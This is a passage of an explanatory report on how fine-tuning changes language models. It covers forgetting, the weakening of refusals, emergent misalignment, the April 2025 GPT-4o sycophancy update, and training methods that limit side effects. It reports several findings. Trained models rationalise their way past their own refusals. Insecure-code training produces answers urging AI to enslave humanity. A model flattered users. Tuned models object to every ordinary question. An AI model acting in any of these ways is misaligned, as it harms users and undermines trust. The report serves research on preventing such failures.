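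Fine-tuning a model in one subject can also make it much worse at another that seems related. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 7-billion-weight model in mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Its coding score rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, but its mathematics score fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. They used LoRA because full fine-tuning also caused a substantial drop.

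### When two tasks use the same parts of a model

A little calculus shows why the same kind of training can help one ability and harm another. Suppose a small training step of size η lowers the loss on task A. To a first approximation, the loss on task B changes by

ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B,

where ∇L_A lists how strongly each weight affects the loss on task A, and ∇L_B does the same for task B. The dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight that matters to only one of the tasks contributes nothing. If a weight matters to both, it improves task B when the two tasks pull it in the same direction, and makes task B worse when they pull in opposite directions. Sharing more weights therefore leaves room for larger side effects of either kind.

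Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied this in four small models. They used three kinds of task, with two datasets for each: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a text, and translating from English into French. Their first step was to find the parts of a model that each task relies on. For example, they gave a model the phrase "a sometimes tedious film", then replaced "tedious" with a placeholder and recorded how the signals inside the model changed. For each connection between two components, they calculated the size of the average of

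g · (a − a′),

where a and a′ are the signals with the original and the altered text, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that signal. This estimates how much the connection contributes to the answer. The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of a model's performance in the cases they checked.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the others. When the two datasets involved the same kind of task, such as two sets of reviews, the model improved on the second in 23 of 24 cases. When the tasks differed, it usually got worse. Li and colleagues report that these losses tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their 400 connections. For instance, a set of film reviews shared 34% of its connections with one translation set, and training Llama-3.2-1B on the reviews almost eliminated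 its ability on that translation set. CoQA, in which someone asks a series of questions about a text, shared 20% with the same translation set, and training on it lowered the translation score by only 8%.

The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The paper reports a positive correlation in all four models, but the figures it lists for the largest, Llama-2-7B, give a slightly negative one. Training that model on questions about a text lowered a translation score by 88%, despite an overlap of only 3.5%. Training it on restaurant and shop reviews barely affected question answering, although the overlap was 44.5%.

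Li and colleagues tested the cause more directly in a second experiment, where they froze the components that two tasks shared and trained only the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they report, which come from two of the models, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the idea that changes to shared components cause the damage. However, freezing any components limits how much a model can change, and the researchers didn't test whether freezing the same number of unshared components would help as much.

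They also found that the layers that changed most in training were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. So how much a model changed overall is a poor guide to which abilities it lost. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 7 billion weights. Nobody has yet shown that a deployer could use overlap to predict side effects in a much larger model.

### Loss of refusals after harmless training

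Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even if the examples contain nothing harmful. Sabbaghi and colleagues first used RL to teach a Mistral model and a Qwen model, each with about 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on either general instructions or GSM8K, a set of school math problems much like the shop's refund questions. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

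Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. After training on GSM8K, the Mistral model's mathematics score rose from 48.4% to 55.5%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 54.9% to 54.1%. In further tests with models of up to 32 billion weights, refusals weakened more as training moved a model further from its starting point, but larger models kept more of their refusals.

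One possible reason is that a set of solved problems contains no refusals, so every example rewards the model for answering. Ren and colleagues found that the style of the solutions also matters. Training on mathematics with long reasoning made all three models they tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same questions and final solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect.

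Before training, these models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they tended to start with a warning, find a justification such as "for educational purposes" while reasoning, and then give the harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without long reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including their own refusals, which would mean that the loss of refusals and the gains in science and code have the same cause.

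Fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to answer. In CapTrack, SFT made Llama and Gemma models refuse more of the harmless but incomplete requests, while DPO made Llama models refuse about 7% fewer unsafe ones. A deployer needs to test both kinds of request, because the shop's assistant could become more cautious about vague questions and still start giving out customers' addresses.

### Emergent misalignment

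Fine-tuning on bad examples can also affect a model's behavior outside the trained task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples praised violence or discussed the role of AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about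 20% of the time. Some of these answers stated that AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended harmful or violent acts. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Comparisons with other training sets show that learning to code was not the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiments, in which the effect didn't arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A referee's report in the paper's *Peer Review File* also notes no effect when the user had asked for insecure code. This suggests that flawed code alone isn't enough, and that it matters whether the user expects good code.

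Other researchers have reproduced the result with different models and kinds of data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by skimming the data.

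*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers asked eight questions 30 times each and had another model score the answers. Alignment fell in all four models. The Qwen models were trained with LoRA, so limiting the training to a small adapter didn't prevent the effect.

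Mixing in good examples reduces the problem, but can also make it harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in its training data, though on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share or jumped suddenly. The model gave misaligned answers more often when questions appeared in a coding context, such as a code template, than when the same questions appeared alone. A deployer who tests a fine-tuned model only in ordinary conversation could miss this. In Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice, the damage was also hard to see when the model reasoned before answering.

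Nature Asia reports that it is still unclear why bad behaviour spreads in this way. One suggestion it describes is that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour in general.

Emergent misalignment comes from harmful training data and is not the normal result of teaching a model a skill. A shop that trains its assistant on correct, courteous refund answers has no reason to expect it. It is still worth checking the examples, especially if another model wrote them or they come from old conversations in which staff gave customers wrong advice.

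### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's behaviour can also get worse because training rewards the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published its own explanation about a week later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that users can rate agreeable answers more highly, so a model trained to earn good ratings may learn to agree.

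OpenAI's checks before the release had not stopped it. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether a model was ready, and it released the model. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because people who enjoy being agreed with tend to rate a sycophantic model highly.

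OpenAI first tried to correct the problem by changing ChatGPT's system prompt late on 27 April. The new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it could only counteract the tendency that training had strengthened. The next day OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This removed the tendency, along with whatever the update had improved.

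## Can fine-tuning be done with fewer side effects?

Restoring the old weights loses the gain from fine-tuning, and LoRA and model merging lost part of it in CapTrack. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the full gain with less damage to other capabilities. Some argue that a model should train on its own answers, because training on answers from another source moves it too far from its starting point. Others reply that a model forgets little under ordinary SFT if the training steps are smaller.

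### Distance from the original model

The argument for using the model's own answers relies on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over possible replies y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as P puts more probability on replies that are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number.

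Suppose the shop's model answers the lamp question with "The refund is $46.92" 50% of the time and "You'll get $46.92 back" 10% of the time, and gets the total wrong in the other 40%. Training could remove the wrong totals and leave the two correct replies in their old ratio of five to one. KL(new‖old) would then be log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. But if all the training examples use the second wording, SFT will push the model towards giving only that reply, which would make the divergence log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models would get every refund right, but the second would be much further from the original.

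RL can only reward answers that the model already gives, so it tends to keep the old ratio between equally rewarded answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a version of this for rewards that mark each answer right or wrong. Under certain conditions, RL converges to the perfect-scoring model with the smallest divergence from the starting one.

They also compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, in mathematics, chemistry and tool use (choosing the right call to an outside program). They trained dozens of versions with different settings and, for each score on the trained task, looked at how well each method could preserve the model's other abilities. As the score on the trained task rose, scores on six general tests hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The drop was largest when the model was trained on mathematics, where even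 small gains came with sharp losses.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a much smaller neural network that classified pictures of digits and clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could learn many equally good ways to answer. KL(old‖new), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and KL(new‖old) explained 93%. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL(old‖new) explained 71%. A measure like this would be convenient for a deployer because it requires only questions from the target task, without a list of the abilities at risk.

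The digit experiment also shows that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. The researchers found the set of correct answers closest to the network's original behaviour and used it for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with RL. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training method, and training on the model's own answers is one way to keep them close to its original behaviour.

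RL also differs from SFT in that it makes wrong answers less probable. To test whether this explains why RL causes less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One was a form of RL that used only correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. The other, SimPO, used both right and wrong answers written by other models, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that the difference comes from whether the model being trained wrote the answers itself. It remains unexplained why a larger change in a model's answers on one task should damage its performance on others.

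### How fresh the answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL they used GRPO. These are the changes for the two larger models, in points, with the average change on the other tests after the slash:

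| Model | Target | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions (IFEval) | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic game | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions (IFEval) | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
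| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic game | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Many RL recipes include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing it made little difference here, except when Llama models were trained on instructions, so the penalty doesn't explain most of RL's advantage.

The model's own answers also have to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, the model still forgot a great deal. For a one-billion-weight Llama model trained on MMLU, scores on the other tests fell by 34.6 points, more than when it was trained on the larger model's answers. But when the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass through the questions, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task. This takes less computation than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

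RL can protect old abilities better than SFT, although the KL divergence each one lowers might suggest the opposite. SFT lowers KL(target‖model), which penalises a model for leaving out anything the target includes. RL lowers KL(model‖target), which lets a model settle on one kind of good answer and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues simulated both with simple bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT because that peak had to move. When the model started with two, RL moved the new-task peak and left the old one in place, while SFT took some probability away from the old one. When they put the new task further away, RL began to forget too.

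Their results give weaker support to KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. On MMLU, the small Llama model had a lower KL divergence when it trained on its own old answers than when it trained on the larger model's answers, but it forgot more.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

RL needs a way to score answers, and many deployers have only examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a method that turns examples into on-policy training. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses the same model in two roles, as a student that sees only the question and as a teacher that also sees an example answer. It works as follows:

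1. The training program takes a question x and its example answer c from the data.
2. The student writes its own answer y.
3. The teacher receives the question, the example, and a request to answer "with a response of your own". It goes through the student's answer and calculates, at each point, how probable it would make every possible next token.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
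5. It moves the teacher's weights 1 to 5% of the way towards the student's and goes on to the next question.

The loss for one answer is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( p_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ).

Suppose the student writes that three lamps cost $55.20 and is about to give that as the refund. The teacher was given a worked answer that includes the 15% discount, so it assigns a high probability to subtracting it next. The student learns the correction in the middle of its own answer and can keep its own way of writing. With SFT, it would also have learned to reproduce the example's wording.

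The fifth step is a compromise between a teacher with fixed weights and one that always has the student's latest weights. The fixed teacher doesn't benefit from what the student has learned, and it led to lower scores in the experiments. The constantly updated teacher made training unstable.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the settings that gave the best target score for each method. The results, in per cent, were:

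| Target | Method | Target score | Average of six other tests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| | SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| | SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| Tool use | Before training | 42.9 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| | SFT | 63.2 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| | SDFT | 70.6 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Medicine | Before training | 30.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| | SFT | 35.5 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
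| | SDFT | 40.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 |

SDFT can also help when a model reasons before it answers but the training examples contain no reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 31.2% of a set of medical questions correctly. After SFT, its answers were shorter and its score fell to 23.5%. After SDFT instead, its answers stayed almost as long as before fine-tuning and its score rose to 43.7%.

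In these experiments, SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and four times as long, because the model being trained has to write an answer at every step. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a model of 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It also didn't work well for teaching a model to reason at length if the model didn't already do so.

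### Moving a prompt into the weights

SDFT transfers the benefit of a prompt to the model's weights. On the tool-use questions, the original model got 42% right, and 100% when its prompt included the example answer. The prompt contained the solution, but the researchers read 50 of the prompted model's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't just copying. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. After SDFT, the model got 70.6% of new questions right with no example in its prompt.

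Lampinen and colleagues found that models also use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model knew nothing about. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the model got 100% right with the relevant article in its prompt, 80% after SFT and 98% after SDFT. In SDFT, the teacher saw both the article and an example answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the student's strict score on direct questions was 75% instead of 89%.

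The idea comes from context distillation, which Shenfeld and colleagues trace to Bai and colleagues (2022) and Snell and colleagues (2022). In context distillation, a model with a prompt s (the teacher) is used to train a copy without the prompt (the student), so that the student's p_θ′(y|x) comes close to the teacher's p_θ(y|s,x). The prompt is usually the same for every question, and the student usually learns from the teacher's text, which makes the training off-policy. SDFT uses a different example for each question and trains on the student's own text. When Shenfeld and colleagues kept SDFT's teacher but trained on the teacher's text, the model did better on tool use than after SFT but worse than after full SDFT.

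The shop could use context distillation to replace a long system prompt and save the cost of processing it. But the student learns to copy everything the prompted model does, so it would probably pick up the prompt's side effects too. In a small example of this, some of Shenfeld and colleagues' students began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly solved the problem. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution, and proposes a more general control that sets how closely the student should follow them.

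### The case for gentler training

Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. They argue that earlier comparisons used settings that made SFT look worse than it is. The settings that matter most are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each update to the weights. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller batch means more updates, which helps make up for a lower learning rate.

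A replication of the SDFT paper's tool-use experiment, with the same model and data, included two SFT runs. One used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, and the other used 0.00001 and 16. The run with the lower learning rate scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question out of 97, but its average on the other tests was 9.27 points higher. SDFT matched the run with the higher learning rate on tool use and scored 0.85 points higher than the run with the lower learning rate on the other tests.

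Shenfeld and colleagues had searched over both learning rates and both batch sizes, but they chose the run with the best score on the target task. A difference of about one question in that score can be enough to select a run with far more forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues. The changes, in points, were as follows, again with the other tests after the slash:

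| Model and target | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the larger model, gentler training removed nearly all of the forgetting and even improved the target score on MMLU. In the smaller model, RL still caused less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000005 for their larger models, but their released training script uses a rate ten times as high for SFT. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the heavy forgetting with the higher rate.

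Chen and colleagues had themselves reported that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but couldn't match the target score, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. However, that test used answers the model had written before training, and they compared only two learning rates.

To compare SFT and SDFT more fairly, Joshi and colleagues tuned both by the sum rule, using their full set of nine other tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results in points were:

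| Target | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. Training on the bar exam with SFT cut the model's mathematics score from 72% to 53%, while SDFT cut it only to 70%. With an average loss of at most 3 points, SFT would gain 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT 18.5. SDFT was also less sensitive to its settings, though it too could cause severe forgetting when the learning rate was too high.

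A lower learning rate and smaller batch size also help when a model learns several tasks in turn. In the SDFT paper, SFT on a new task quickly erased the model's ability on the previous one. Joshi and colleagues reproduced this by training a model on chemistry and then on tool use. When they lowered both settings for the tool-use stage, the model learned the new task and kept its chemistry ability about as well as with SDFT.

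### How small the steps can be

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued for low learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to decide whether a product matches a shopping search. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the models usually scored about as well on the target task as they did with much higher rates, and they kept more of their ability in mathematics, coding and following instructions. In some cases, though, the low rate led to noticeably lower target scores, and in others the models still lost some of their other abilities.

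Their theory suggests why. Let Δ be the improvement on the target and λ the size of each step, with both performance changes measured by how well the model predicts text. Under certain assumptions, the loss on text that the model already predicts well is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same improvement, smaller steps reduce the second term. They leave the first term unchanged, so the theory doesn't promise that forgetting will disappear even with tiny steps. The formula is also only an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

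Under the same theory, the largest safe step shrinks as the examples contain more tokens that the model finds improbable. With four times as many such tokens in each example, the safe step is half as large. This fits their finding that the models tolerated a learning rate five times as high when the shopping examples contained only the right label, with no written reasoning. The theory could also help explain the benefit of using a model's own answers, which contain few tokens that the model finds improbable.

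Lin and colleagues therefore propose TALR, which gives improbable tokens less weight in the loss. On the medical task at the low learning rate, TALR raised the average general score of three models from the 69.2% of ordinary SFT to 71.7%, but lowered the target score from 53.4% to 50.1%. The sum of the two scores was slightly higher with ordinary SFT. Lin and colleagues recommend trying a low learning rate first, and using TALR only when deployers need to retain more general capability.

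### What the dispute leaves open

Gentler SFT is compatible with the idea that KL divergence predicts forgetting, because a lower learning rate usually keeps a model closer to its starting point. The digit experiment had already shown that SFT can cause less forgetting than RL. Joshi and colleagues found no early warning of forgetting in the size of the weight changes or in the training loss. That agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight changes are a poor predictor, but it doesn't test KL divergence. Their results do contradict the stronger claim that a model has to learn from its own answers to keep its other abilities.

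Their criticism also applies less well to *RL's Razor* than to the SDFT paper. *RL's Razor* compared dozens of settings for each method on both gain and retention, and SFT still did worse. This may be because the range of settings was too narrow or because the smaller model was more fragile. The largest difference was in mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues did not use as a training task.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate the effect of the teacher from that of on-policy training. Its method, GCD, uses the same kind of teacher as SDFT, but the student never generates an answer. Instead, both models are run on the example answer, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Other plausible tokens therefore keep some of their probability, whereas SFT treats the example's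 token as the only right choice.

Averaged over four tasks, GCD learned more than SFT in all four models tested, and SDFT learned less than SFT. After training on tool use, SDFT had the best retention in three of the four models, while GCD retained only slightly more than SFT in most of them. So training a model on its own answers seems to protect its other abilities, but some of that protection may come from learning less. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B kept its average on the other tests unchanged after SDFT, but its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%.

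Large losses from SFT still occur. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points across the models tested. The direct comparisons between SFT and on-policy training all used models with at most 14 billion weights, so they can't show which method would do less damage to a much larger model.

For now, a deployer with only example answers has good reason to start with SFT at several low learning rates and test how well each version retains its other capabilities. If no version scores high enough on the target task without forgetting too much, as on the bar exam, SDFT may be worth the extra compute.

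### The wording of the training questions

The wording of the prompts in training examples can also affect forgetting. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and then on another. They used 21 versions of the second task's instruction, the original and 20 paraphrases of about the same length. They then tested each model on both tasks and on a third it had never trained on.

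The wording of the instruction barely affected the task the model had just learned, but it greatly affected the others. One instruction for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, was "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review". With it, the score on the earlier task was 65% lower than with the original instruction. With the instruction "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", the score was 91% higher. These are relative changes, which can be large when the original score is low, but Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

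Wordings that preserved performance on the earlier task also tended to help on unseen tasks. Random differences between training runs could produce this pattern, since a run that damages one ability may damage several, but they wouldn't explain why the researchers could partly predict the outcome before training. The best predictor was the loss on the example answers. Wordings that already made those answers more probable tended to cause less forgetting.

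This suggests a precaution that takes little extra work, which Shi and colleagues call SAPO. Before training, the deployer has a model write several paraphrases of the instruction, measures the loss with each on a sample of the examples, and trains with the one that gives the lowest loss. The shop could try this with "Work out the customer's refund" and a few alternatives. Like lowering the learning rate or using the model's own answers, SAPO reduces how much the model has to change.

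### Prompts that absorb a bad habit

If the shop includes the system prompt s in every training example, what the model learns can also depend on that prompt. Training raises p_θ(y|s,x) but may not raise p_θ(y|x) as much. The assistant may therefore lose part of its gain if the shop later removes or rewrites the prompt.

Inoculation prompting uses this effect to keep a model from learning something unwanted. Suppose the shop's 500 worked refunds come from old conversations in which the staff were rude. The shop could train with the system prompt "You are rude to customers" and leave it out when it deploys the model. The shop hopes the model will learn the arithmetic in general but connect the rudeness with the prompt.

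The SFT loss gives a reason to expect this. For each token, the push to make it more probable is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that token. If a rude word has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so training on the rude word changes the weights much less. The prompt does little to make the right total more probable, so the model still has to learn the arithmetic.

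Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on examples with two traits at once, such as Spanish answers written in capital letters. After training with a prompt that asked for Spanish, the model wrote in capitals but mostly in English when the prompt was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. This fits the earlier finding that the misalignment didn't arise when the user had asked for insecure code.

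Critics point out that the unwanted behaviour may remain. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculated models behaved well on the usual test questions, but that prompts similar in form to the training prompt could bring the misaligned behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. In the shop's case, an instruction such as "You are never rude to customers" might make the assistant rude. The shop would miss this if it tested the model without a system prompt and then deployed it with one.

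Inoculation also requires the deployer to know in advance which trait to name, and it may make some of the wanted skill depend on the prompt. If the shop can identify the rude replies, rewriting or removing them is safer. Inoculation is more useful when the bad habit is spread throughout data that the shop can't easily replace. The shop should then test the assistant without a system prompt and with several similar to the one used in training.

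## Which has fewer side effects when both are tried?

Most studies test either system prompts or fine-tuning, so comparing their side effects usually means comparing results from different models, tasks and tests. Only a few researchers have tried both methods on the same ability and also measured the effect on other abilities. In their results, the damage to other abilities depended at least as much on the examples used to write the prompt or train the model as on which method was used.

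### Catching false assumptions

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant why the guarantee lasts five years, when it actually lasts two. The assistant should correct the mistake, but models often go along with it. If the shop makes its assistant look for such mistakes, it may also start objecting to questions that contain no mistakes.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured both effects. They used the prompt optimiser GEPA to rewrite a plain question-answering prompt for Gemini 3 Flash and for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model. For each model, they ran GEPA once with only questions that contained false assumptions and once with ordinary questions as well. They fine-tuned a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, with LoRA. No model received both an optimised prompt and fine-tuning, but they also tried several hand-written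 prompts on Qwen.

The table below covers the two question sets on which fine-tuning was tried. Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer, and CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored 4 or 5, meaning the model corrected a false assumption in the question or answered an ordinary question normally. The models had no reference passages.

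| Model | Method | Cancer-Myth: false assumptions | Cancer-Myth: ordinary questions | CREPE: false assumptions | CREPE: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain prompt | 29 | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| | GEPA, false assumptions only | 97 | 25 | 83 | 86 |
| | GEPA, both kinds | 50 | 97 | 82 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Plain prompt | 4 | 100 | 43 | 97 |
| | GEPA, false assumptions only | 75 | 79 | 56 | 62 |
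| | GEPA, both kinds | 20 | 98 | 42 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain prompt | 1 | 100 | 24 | 98 |
| | Prompt to look for errors | 7 | 96 | 18 | 89 |
| | Two-step prompt | 81 | 0 | 23 | 97 |
| | LoRA | 89 | 0 | 19 | 93 |

Qwen is the only model that allows a direct comparison. On the cancer questions, fine-tuning made it correct 89% of false assumptions, but also made it object to every ordinary question. The two-step prompt, which has the model first check a question for a false assumption and then explain what is wrong if it finds one, had almost the same effect, including the objections to ordinary questions.

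GEPA's prompts also did the most damage when they were optimised only on questions with false assumptions. Adding ordinary questions almost eliminated the damage on Cancer-Myth, but it also removed most of the gain. GEPA may have had a small advantage because it optimised its prompts against the same judge that scored the final replies.

The LoRA learning rate, 0.00025, does not seem to explain Qwen's collapse on its own, because Wang and colleagues used the same rate on CREPE, where the fine-tuned model still answered 93% of ordinary questions normally. A poorly chosen rate can cause heavy forgetting, though. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that adapting the rate to the loss reduced the total damage from SFT across six experiments from 61.9 points to 3.9.

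The training data is a better explanation. For CREPE, the researchers had ordinary questions from the same forum. Cancer-Myth has no model answers for its ordinary questions, so they used general science questions instead. Every cancer question in the training data therefore contained a false assumption, and the model could do well in training by objecting to every question about cancer. A lower rate might have softened the effect, but the researchers report only one rate.

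Another result suggests that the model had learned to object to questions more than to check their assumptions. With all the source passages in its prompt, it corrected only 8% of the false assumptions about cancer but still objected to every ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to weak fact-checking. They gave models individual assumptions from the cancer questions and asked whether each was true. Without reference passages, Qwen correctly labelled 96% of the false assumptions but only 16% of the true ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 93% and 33%. Encouraging such a model to check assumptions makes it object more often without making it better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

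Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain false assumptions. Let p be their share. On Cancer-Myth, the GEPA prompt built on both kinds of question gained Gemini 21 points on false assumptions and cost it 3 on ordinary questions, so it gives more good replies overall if

21p > 3(1 − p),

or if p is above 12.5%. For the prompt built on false assumptions alone, the gain was 68 points and the loss 75, so p would have to exceed 52%. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false assumption in about 13%. Using that share and the full 1-to-5 scores, they conclude that the plain prompt is best overall. They add that the share may be higher in fields such as medicine, where people who ask questions often know little about the subject.

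### Refusing harmful requests

A student in a Harvard course on AI alignment and safety tested whether a system prompt could replace safety training. The student wrote three system prompts for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training. The first asked the model in a few sentences to be helpful, honest and harmless, the second set out eight principles, and the third gave about 30 lines of rules. The student tried each prompt alone and in every combination, and compared the results with those of RealSafe-R1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

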